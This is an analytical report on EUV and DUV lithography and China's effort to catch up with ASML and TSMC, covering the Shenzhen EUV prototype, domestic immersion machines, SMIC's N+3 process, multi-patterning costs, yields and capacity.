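ASML's DUV machines print a half-pitch of 38 nm, a k1 of about 0.27, so better lenses or coatings can improve this very little. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nm, which a fab can reach with DUV only by multi-patterning.

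Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and work at a k1 near 0.32:

0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 13.1 nm

EUV optics gather a much narrower cone of light than DUV optics do, but EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter. ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, widen the cone by raising the numerical aperture to 0.55, and they print lines of about 8 nm.

### Inside an EUV machine

The light comes from molten tin. ASML's *Light & lasers* describes a generator that fires 50,000 droplets a second, each 25 micrometres wide and moving at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, then a stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma that emits light at 13.5 nm. The pulses must be timed precisely because a droplet travels its own width in about a third of a microsecond. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source, and Trumpf of Germany supplies the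 laser.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors. Each has more than 100 thin layers that together reflect the light, and Zeiss polishes each mirror until the bumps are smaller than an atom. ASML says that if a mirror were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be one millimetre tall. The machine also has to hold each mirror in position to within a nanometre.

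Even a mirror this good reflects only about 70% of EUV light. The mask is itself a mirror, and six more mirrors project its image onto the wafer. After these seven reflections, only about 8% (0.7^7) of the light that reaches the mask is left. Light is also lost earlier, at the mirrors that gather and shape it before the mask. A machine therefore needs a very powerful source to expose wafers quickly.

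Hoya and AGC, both Japanese, make most of the blank masks, and chipmakers or specialist firms add the patterns. A blank has to be almost perfectly flat. A bump 3.4 nm high shortens the light's path by twice its height, or half a wavelength. Light reflected from the bump then cancels light from the surrounding surface, which may leave a flaw on every chip.

ASML designs the moving stages that carry the mask and the wafer. The machine exposes a pattern by sweeping a narrow strip of light across the mask. Because the mask's pattern is four times as large as its image on the wafer, the mask has to move exactly four times as fast as the wafer. Errors in this motion add to the overlay error, which is the misalignment between layers. Stoeldraijer (2009), presenting ASML's plans at an EUV conference, gave overlay limits of 7 nm for the first demonstration machines and 3 nm, about the width of a dozen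 silicon atoms, for a later production model.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML's network has 5,100 suppliers. ASML bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the machine's mirrors works only for ASML, which owns 24.9% of the subsidiary.

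### Why EUV took ASML so long

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | An industry consortium begins commercial development of EUV; ASML joins in 1999 |
| 2001 | ASML assigns a small team to build a prototype |
| 2006 | ASML ships two demonstration machines, to research centres in Belgium and New York State |
| 2008 | The New York machine makes the first full-field test chips |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine, the NXE:3100 |
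| 2017 | ASML ships the NXE:3400B, for high-volume production |
| 2018–2019 | Samsung and TSMC start using EUV in production |
| 2020 | TSMC uses it for 5 nm chips |

Some accounts, including heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, say ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001. ASML's own history, *Making EUV*, says the project only began that year and produced its first prototypes in 2006.

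By 2006 ASML's machines could print good images, but only slowly. ASML (2006) said the two machines it had shipped met their targets for overlay and for imaging a full field, the largest area a machine exposes in one sweep (about the size of a very large AI chip). They could process only five wafers an hour. In 2009 ASML planned to reach 60 an hour in 2010 and 125 in 2012. The six NXE:3100 machines at customers' sites soon achieved overlay below 2 nm, but productivity remained the main problem. ASML did not ship a machine that could process 125 wafers an hour until 2017.

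The light source caused most of the delay. ASML tried xenon as the fuel before switching to tin. It then had to hit every tin droplet with a laser, get more light out of each, and keep tin debris from coating the mirror that collects the light, while the machine ran day and night.

The slower a lithography machine runs, the more each exposure costs. Suppose a machine costs $250 million, lasts five years and runs 80% of the time. Its price adds $32 to each exposure at 220 wafers an hour, the rate of ASML's recent models, but about $1,400 at five wafers an hour. At the slower rate, a wafer that needs 20 EUV exposures would cost more than $28,000 in machine time alone, well above the roughly $20,000 that TSMC reportedly charges for a finished 3 nm wafer.

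ASML almost ran out of money before EUV paid off, according to heise online. Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in the company to keep the work going. They also contributed experience. Many faults appear only when a fab runs real wafers, and fixing them takes engineers who know the chip process as well as engineers who know the machine. A TSMC director responsible for EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team".

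### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said it generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

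The team includes former ASML engineers, some of them recently retired. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. China's wider programme for recruiting chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, who had led ASML's light source technology, now heads a group at a Shanghai research institute that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

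The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer, and uses components from Nikon and Canon of Japan. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of EUV and DUV machines, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus. A camera films each desk, in what looks like an attempt to record skills that the original builders never wrote down.

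The optics are the weakest part of the prototype. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the machine operational by getting EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Former ASML staff can help less with this than with the rest of the machine, because ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, whose employees know how to polish them.

Reuters relied on anonymous sources for most of this, and nobody has shown the machine in public. Huawei, which Reuters says coordinates the companies and institutes involved, did not comment at the time. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who chairs its consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Two months earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reported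 that the prototype had yet to expose a wafer.

ASML's demonstration machine made test chips two years after delivery, which makes the 2028 target more plausible. But that machine could already project a full-field image when it left the factory, and EUV took another decade to reach volume production.

### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The company dates from 2024 and grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Staff at the stand said the system was 90% Chinese-made, used the same technical approach as the leading foreign maker, and was three to five years from mass production (上观新闻's *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*).

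Langdao's product page lists an EUV light source with a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV output and over 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display in Shanghai (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026).

| Source | EUV power |
|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, tin plasma | over 15 W |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, electric discharge assisted by a laser | about 100 W |
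| ASML, current production machines | 600 W |
| ASML, proof of concept, February 2026 | 1,000 W |

ASML's figures allow a rough estimate of how many wafers a machine with a 15-watt light source could process. TrendForce (2026) reports that ASML expects to increase output from about 220 wafers an hour at 600 watts to about 330 at 1,000 watts by the end of the decade. If the extra power accounts for the whole gain, each wafer takes 13.6 seconds to expose and 2.7 seconds to handle at 600 watts. At 15 watts, exposure would take 40 times as long, and the machine would finish six or seven wafers an hour, about as many as ASML's demonstration machines did in 2006. This estimate assumes that the mirrors are as good as Zeiss's and that both companies measure power at the same point.

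Increasing EUV power requires more than a bigger laser. At Langdao's ratio of laser power to EUV light, producing 600 watts of EUV would take a laser of about 40 kilowatts, and all that energy would hit tin droplets near a delicate mirror. Lin Nan's group, which uses a different kind of laser, converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% that Tom's Hardware gives as the commercial requirement. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) names long-term stability as a major challenge alongside power.

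Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that South Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. These motives are plausible and a good reason to discount the publicity, but they don't show whether the light source works. The company listed a power of only 15 watts, and it would probably have claimed more if it wanted only to impress.

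### The first Chinese immersion machines

China has been trying to build DUV machines for much longer. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to do so, with state support. AI Futures Project's history of the company describes mostly disappointments. SMEE sold an early DUV machine for a few years, earned about $50 million from it and dropped it because few customers were interested. In 2011 it built a prototype of a more advanced machine, for 90 nm chips, but it has sold hardly any. Its machines sold mainly for chip packaging, which uses much coarser patterns, and in 2025 SMEE moved that business into a separate company. In 2023 a shareholder announced online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then promptly deleted the post.

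A newer group of companies has moved faster. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker, started in 2021, after Huawei lost access to TSMC. Its affiliate Yuliangsheng followed in 2022. Both reportedly employ former Huawei engineers, though Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. In 2025, SMIC began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng. The machine resembles an ASML model from about 2008 and prints 28 nm-class chips with a single exposure per layer.

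*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first production immersion machines. Aishengna has 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in registered capital and has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to send the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. Aishengna's planned output for 2026 is about 4% of that number, and its planned output for 2027 is about 15%.

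A *Financial Times* report in September put the number higher, at 12 machines by the end of 2026, but named Yuliangsheng as the producer. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes that the two reports name different producers. The reports may still include some of the same machines, since Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. None of the companies has published production figures.

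These machines also depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that supply delays limited 2026 output to about five machines. The *Financial Times* found that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market. That market could hardly supply 20 machines a year for long. Huawei's investment arm has put money into the Chinese lens maker Fujian Zhiqi Photonics and into RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources.

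Huawei is also persuading fabs to try the machines. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan describes the company's part in the DUV effort as "a project management role" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that academics had approved the country's lithography machines but "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". SMIC and Huawei are now testing Yuliangsheng's machine on simpler chips than the AI processors it is eventually meant to make, and SMIC still relies on ASML for production.

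### What makes a machine useful to a fab

A first exposure proves that the light, lens, mask and stages can work together once. After the news about Aishengna, JP Morgan analysts wrote that volume production depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

Throughput determines how many machines a fab needs. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month and each wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, or 1.2 million exposures in all. ASML's current flagship immersion machine can do 330 wafers an hour. If it runs at that speed 80% of the time, seven machines are enough. If a new machine does 100 an hour and works half the time, the fab needs 34. The 25 or so machines that Aishengna planned for 2026 and 2027 together would not be enough for this one fab. (The Chinese machine's real speed is unknown, as is its overlay.)

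Buying more machines cannot make up for poor overlay. When two exposures print alternate lines, any misalignment between them narrows one gap and widens the next. If the gaps should be 20 nm, ASML's flagship, whose overlay Tom's Hardware gives as 2.5 nm, would leave at least 17.5 nm. An error of 15 nm would leave only 5 nm, and many lines would touch. In December 2025, SMEE contracted to build a machine for the Chinese government with a specified overlay of 15 nm. That machine is for much coarser patterns, where such an error may be acceptable, but it gives some idea of how far SMEE's production machines are from advanced work.

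The layers a Chinese machine prints also have to line up with those printed by ASML's machines, because fabs use different machines for different layers. Every lens distorts the image slightly in its own way, so two machines may print layers that do not match even if each is very consistent.

Reliability takes the longest to prove. Light pulses warm the lens by thousandths of a degree, enough to distort the image and ruin chips, so ASML's machines constantly adjust thousands of small actuators to compensate. Other faults may appear only after months of vibration, wear and contamination. Since every wafer passes through lithography dozens of times, one unreliable machine can hold up much of a fab. Aishengna is only starting to collect data on such failures from its customers, which ASML has done for decades.

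### How soon could China catch up?

AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines might enter large-scale commercial use. One method counts from the start of China's efforts and assumes they will take as long as the original development did. The other matches China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML took to get from that machine to large-scale commercial use. For example, the group considers the Shenzhen prototype about level with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV 12 to 14 years later, so the same pace from 2025 would put China at that stage in 2037–2039.

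| Milestone | From the start of China's efforts | From the latest prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV machines for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The 2028 and 2030 targets for the Shenzhen machine are for working chips from a prototype, so they don't contradict these dates. As AI Futures Project acknowledges, the dates are only a starting point. They come from one company's history and assume that China will move at ASML's pace, and people disagree about whether it will.

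There are good reasons to expect China to develop EUV faster than ASML did. ASML had to find out whether EUV could work at all and which fuel, lasers and materials to use. Chinese engineers can now find many of the answers in ASML's published research and patents, and can skip xenon as a fuel. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer quoted by Reuters, said a Chinese EUV source was feasible and "just a question of timeline". ASML also had to convince its suppliers that EUV would make money, while the Chinese state can pay suppliers whether or not it does. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese fabs might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, compared with the tens that ASML sold in its early years. AI systems could also help write the millions of lines of code an EUV machine runs on and improve simulations, which could replace some experiments.

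Recruited engineers may matter most. In a 2021 survey by CSET, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They gave them about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to inspection machines combined.

One reason to expect slower progress is that China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's. Zeiss and Trumpf were world leaders before EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts are research institutes or young companies. Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of SMIC, has called ASML "merely the integrator" of other firms' work, according to Tom's Hardware, so hiring ASML's staff brings in only part of the knowledge needed. China would also have to learn how to make masks and light-sensitive coatings for EUV. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the coatings for even the main types of DUV, so a fully Chinese EUV machine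 might still depend on chemicals from Japan.

Chinese fabs have run ASML's immersion machines for years, so they can test a Chinese immersion machine by printing the same layer on both and comparing the results. They can also start with easy layers and move to harder ones as the machine improves. No Chinese fab has run an EUV machine, so its engineers would have to develop the machine and the process at the same time. If a test chip failed, they might not know whether the machine or the process had caused the failure.

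The faster scenario is therefore more convincing for DUV. Chinese immersion machines could be doing routine work on 28 nm chips by the end of the 2020s if domestic lenses and light sources prove good enough, and 7 nm production in the early 2030s is plausible. For EUV, test chips around 2030 seem possible, but volume production before the mid-2030s would require China to solve optics and reliability problems much faster than ASML did. Industry forecasts vary widely. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, while the analyst Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030.

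A group at China's Tsinghua University hopes to avoid ASML's design by generating EUV light with a particle accelerator, a ring 100 to 150 metres around. The group has reportedly received money for a test site. Such a source might provide more power than ASML's tin droplets, but a machine using it would still need the mirrors, masks and stages.

A Chinese EUV machine could be worth using long before it matched ASML's. Chinese fabs cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, so they would compare a domestic one with the cost and lost yield of extra DUV exposures. Under the earlier assumptions about price and running time, a machine that processed 50 wafers an hour would add about $140 per exposure, more than four times ASML's figure. A fab might well pay that if it had no other way to print such fine lines in one exposure.

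## SMIC's 7-nanometre processes: advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on a process called N+3, using ASML's immersion DUV machines and no EUV. N+3 fits slightly more transistors into a square millimetre than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. But TSMC had N6 in volume production five years earlier and can almost certainly run it more cheaply. TSMC's newest process is more than twice as dense as N+3. SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC when the controls on its equipment began, so the controls explain only part of the gap.

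### From 14 nm to N+3

SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019 (AnandTech, *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*). These were its first chips with FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin of silicon that the gate can control from three sides. Earlier that year, SMIC was developing a 10 nm process and a 7 nm process that would use EUV (Shilov, 2019, *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019*). But SMIC could not buy an EUV machine, so it had to develop 7 nm without one.

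SMIC called its next processes N+1 and N+2 and said little about them. Most of what outsiders know comes from companies that buy the finished products and cut the chips open. In 2022 one of them, TechInsights, found 7 nm features in an SMIC chip for mining bitcoin. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt called this a big jump from 14 nm but expected SMIC's output to be very limited. A mining chip is a relatively easy first product because it is small and repeats one simple circuit many times.

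N+2 appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030, which Huawei put in its Mate 80 phones in November 2025. Observers disagreed over whether that chip was a 5 nm, 6 nm or improved N+2 design until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3.

| SMIC process | Volume production | Comparable TSMC process | Volume production | Lag |
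|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2015 | 28 nm | 2011 | 4 years |
| 14 nm | late 2019 | 16 nm | 2015 | 4 years |
| N+1 | 2021, probably in small quantities | N7 | 2018 | 3 years |
| N+2 | 2023 | N7 | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | 2025 | N6 | 2020 | 5 years |

The three-year lag for N+1 flatters SMIC, because TSMC was making N7 chips for millions of phones in its first year.

### Engineers from TSMC and Samsung

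Richard Chang, a Taiwanese executive, founded SMIC in 2000 and hired a team of engineers from TSMC, according to the business site Verdict. SMIC started quickly, installing its first equipment in August 2001 and reaching qualified production by December (Nenni, 2009, *TSMC versus SMIC*). TSMC's Arizona fab later took six to eight months just to get from trial wafers to volume production, though on a far more complex process.

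TSMC attributed SMIC's speed to theft and sued in December 2003. It said SMIC had hired away more than 100 employees with access to sensitive process data. Witnesses estimated that SMIC had copied about 90% of its 180 nm logic process. The evidence included emails in which SMIC's chief operating officer asked a TSMC employee to send process recipes and training manuals. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, alleging that SMIC had kept copying, even reproducing typing errors, for its 130 nm and 90 nm processes.

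In November 2009 a California jury agreed with TSMC on 61 of 65 alleged misappropriations (Liu 2009, *TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court*). A week later SMIC agreed to pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid under the first settlement (TSMC 2009). Copied documents evidently worked well for people who had used them at TSMC. But they covered only processes that TSMC had already finished, and SMIC fell further behind on the generations that followed.

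Liang Mong-song is the engineer most closely associated with SMIC's recovery. He spent 17 years at TSMC, left in 2009 and later held a senior research post at Samsung. TSMC sued him, alleging that he had passed on its secrets. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing what he knew, according to the law firm TIPLO's report *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). Accounts differ on what the case established. 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* reports a finding, based partly on outside experts' comparison of the two companies' processes, that Liang's disclosures had enabled Samsung to copy TSMC's FinFET process. CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* (2015) describes the leaks only as alleged.

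SMIC hired Liang as co-chief executive in 2017, and two years later it was making 14 nm chips. In a letter to the board, printed in English in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years. He thought an average company would need more than ten. TSMC took seven years to go from volume production at 28 nm to volume production at 7 nm, but Liang was counting only development time. SMIC had also started work on 14 nm before he arrived, in a 2015 venture with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec. He clearly sped up SMIC's progress, but it isn't known by how much.

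The letter was Liang's resignation. In December 2020 SMIC's board brought back Chiang Shang-yi, who had just left the failed HSMC project in Wuhan, and ranked him above Liang. Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020) reports that Liang learned of this shortly before the vote. Days later the United States blacklisted SMIC, which admitted that developing chips at 10 nm or below would be difficult. Analysts told Caixin that the company would almost certainly have to fall back on older technology, and Liang's fixation on 7 nm looked impractical. Liang stayed but gave up his board seat, and less than three years later Huawei's phones contained chips made with N+2.

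Besides Liang, SMIC recruited many engineers from TSMC, and *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) credits them with part of SMIC's progress. Leading firms still go to court over such moves. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel (Bloomberg, *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel*, 2025).

### Double and quadruple patterning

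In one exposure, ASML's best immersion machines can print lines with a pitch, or full spacing, of 76 nm. A 7 nm-class chip needs wires about half that far apart. SMIC gets them with a method called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints parallel lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm, and an etching tool transfers them into a temporary material.
2. A deposition tool coats the lines with a thin, even film, which covers their tops, their sides and the floor between them.
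3. An etching tool cuts straight down. It clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it standing against the sides.
4. Another etch removes the original lines. Each has left two thin walls, one from either side, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The fab uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

The method is called "self-aligned" because the width of the first lines and the thickness of the film set the positions of the walls, so the machine does not have to fit a second set of lines between the first.

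Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first set of walls as the starting lines. Lines printed at 130 nm become walls at 65 nm and then at 32.5 nm. A single exposure is limited to 76 nm, so in principle double patterning can reach 38 nm and quadruple patterning 19 nm.

The walls always form long parallel lines, joined in loops at their ends, but a circuit needs short wires that stop in particular places. The fab must cut the lines with further exposures, and cuts too close together to print in one exposure need separate masks. A layer of wiring that EUV could print with one mask may, without it, need one mask for the lines and two to four more for the cuts.

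### What the extra steps cost

The cuts bring back the need for accurate overlay. Suppose the wires and the gaps between them are equally wide, and a cut is as wide as one wire plus one gap. The cut can then miss its target by a quarter of the pitch before it leaves part of the wire behind or damages the next one. That allows an error of 20 nm at a pitch of 80 nm, 10 nm at 40 nm and about 8 nm at 32.5 nm. Errors in the cut's size and the wire's position use up some of this allowance, leaving less for overlay error.

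Small errors in the width of the first lines also make the final spacing uneven. In the 80 nm example, lines 20 nm wide with a 20 nm film on each side leave equal gaps of 20 nm. If the lines come out 22 nm wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. A second round of patterning adds its own error to that of the first. The finished wires differ slightly in width and therefore in electrical resistance, so signals take longer to travel through some than others.

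Extra exposures also lengthen production. Fabs commonly need a day or more for each exposure and its related steps, so ten more exposures would add about two weeks to a three-month manufacturing process. Engineers would also wait about two weeks longer for the result of each full trial.

The effect on yield depends on how well a fab controls each step. If ten extra exposures add 100 steps and each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the fab loses about 1% of its chips (0.9999^100 ≈ 0.99). At a 99.9% success rate, it loses almost 10%. Multi-patterning is therefore cheapest for the firms with the most know-how, and those firms can also buy EUV machines.

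Patel and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running a 5 nm-class process without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60%. Since lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a 5 nm wafer, the whole wafer would cost 17 or 18% more. A lower yield could easily add more. If yield also fell from 80% to 60%, each working chip would cost about 57% more.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed public account of N+3. Their team cut thin slices through a Kirin 9030 and a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. They sampled only a few places on each chip, so their measurements are approximate.

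| Part of the chip | N+3 pitch | Likely patterning in N+3 | Pitch the machine prints | N6 pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | quadruple | 128 nm | 34 nm |
| M0, the lowest wiring | 32.5 nm | quadruple | 130 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 | 38 nm | double | 76 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 | 40 nm | double | 80 nm | about 40 nm |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | single exposure | 80–82 nm | varies by design |

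M1 is exactly at the limit of double patterning, and M2 is very near it. SMIC can hardly shrink the wiring in these layers any further without moving them to quadruple patterning as well. TSMC needs no more than double patterning for the N6 wiring in the table.

The photographs also show some of the difficulty of making wires this close together. The M0 wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, as expected from quadruple patterning. Their trenches narrow towards the bottom much more than those of M1 and M2. Some narrowing is deliberate, because it helps the copper fill the trench, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent in M0 to the tight pitch.

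They put N+3's density at 113.4 MTr/mm² and N6's at 107.7. Both figures come from the size of the standard cells, small blocks of transistors that designers place in rows to build up a circuit. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. Ahmad and Wagner's figures fit a simple rule, with both lengths in nanometres:

density ≈ 1,474,000 / (gate pitch × cell height)

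SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 both have a gate pitch of 57 nm. N+3's cells are 228 nm high and N6's are 240 nm, which accounts for all of N+3's 5% lead in density. SMIC gets the shorter cell partly by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas TSMC places it to one side in N6.

N+2 has a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm, so the rule gives about 93 MTr/mm², close to TSMC's original 7 nm process. N+3 is therefore about 22% denser than N+2. The gain is also visible in the finished product, where each of the Kirin's middle-sized processor cores shrank by about 22% even though Huawei barely changed their design.

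SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* described SMIC's first 7 nm chip as an apparent close copy of TSMC's. SMIC's N+3 process is clearly not a copy of TSMC's N6. It has three M1 wires for every two gates, while N6 has one per gate, and its contact design is different. It has more in common with Intel's troubled 10 nm process, which used the same contact placement and wire-to-gate ratio, along with heavy multi-patterning. SMIC could learn from Intel's published choices, but it still had to make them work in its own fab.

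Even so, Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 less mature than N6 and more expensive. They found only one type of cell in the Kirin, while TSMC offers N6 customers a compact type and a faster one. The Kirin performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on integer calculations with 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

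### Why N+3 is not ahead of Intel's 18A

The M0 wires in N+3 are closer together than those in the Panther Lake processors Intel makes on 18A, its newest process, where the pitch is 36 nm. The comparison attracted headlines, but M0 wires only connect transistors within a cell. SMIC needs this tight spacing because it runs five M0 wires between the cell's power lines, where N+2 and N6 have four.

Intel's 18A process puts the power lines on the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signals, so Intel can leave the wires further apart and still build a denser chip. 18A can also make M0 wires at a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake mostly uses larger, faster cells that don't need them. 18A also has gate-all-around transistors, which N+3 lacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that N+3 is 38%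 less dense than 18A when 18A uses its most compact cells, which implies about 184 million transistors per mm² for 18A.

### How far behind TSMC is SMIC?

TSMC's N3P process, in production since late 2024, is about 4% denser than N3E, or about 224 MTr/mm², so N+3 has roughly half its density. TSMC says a typical chip on N2, its newest process, is at least 15% denser than one on N3E. That would mean about 250 MTr/mm², and early outside estimates for N2's most compact cells go as high as 313, so N+3 has between 36% and 45% of N2's density. These ratios are rough because the estimates come from different analysts using different methods.

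SMIC's lag in years depends on the measure. Its N+3 process arrived five years after TSMC's N6, but six years after N7+, TSMC's first EUV process, which reached roughly the same density in 2019. TSMC moved well past that density in 2020 with N5, at about 138 MTr/mm². TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also finds that N+3 is still significantly behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The lag in phone performance is shorter, at three years, because the comparison is with Android flagships, which are easier to match than Apple's phones. An Apple core from 2020, made on N5, is 57% faster than the Kirin's best core at about the same power.

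### Yield and capacity in 2026

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Patel and colleagues heard from sources in China in 2023 that N+2 had about 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's figure for N5 and N6. The yield formula, exp(−D × A), shows what this would mean for chips of different sizes:

| Die | SMIC N+2, at 0.14 defects per cm² | TSMC, at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 cm², the size of the Kirin 9030 | 82% | 91% |
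| 8 cm², about the size of the H100's die | 33% | 57% |

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this is hearsay, but they also point to the clean-looking transistors in TechInsights' images and the small variation in performance between Mate 60 phones. Some commentators at the time put the yield at only 10%. For a chip of about one square centimetre, a yield that low would mean more than two defects per square centimetre, about 16 times the figure Patel and colleagues had heard.

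In March 2026 Reuters reported that analysts still considered SMIC's 7 nm yields weak. That fits the lower defect figure if the analysts had large AI chips in mind. None of these numbers covers N+3, which probably does worse because of its extra patterning. They also leave out chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power. The Kirin 9030's smaller cores could not hold their advertised top speeds in tests, which may be due to such a problem or to heat.

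Estimates of capacity differ by a factor of three. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports a projection that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the newspaper Nikkei: fewer than 20,000 wafers for the whole country in February. The higher estimate may include 14 nm lines, and it measures capacity rather than actual output.

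SMIC's accounts fit the lower figure of 20,000 wafers a month more easily than 60,000. If a 7 nm-class wafer sells for $8,000, 60,000 a month would bring in $1.44 billion a quarter, or 45% of SMIC's record revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That would be surprising for a company that credits its growth mainly to power-management, memory and controller chips. At 20,000 a month, the share would be 15%. The $8,000 price is a guess, so this is only a rough check.

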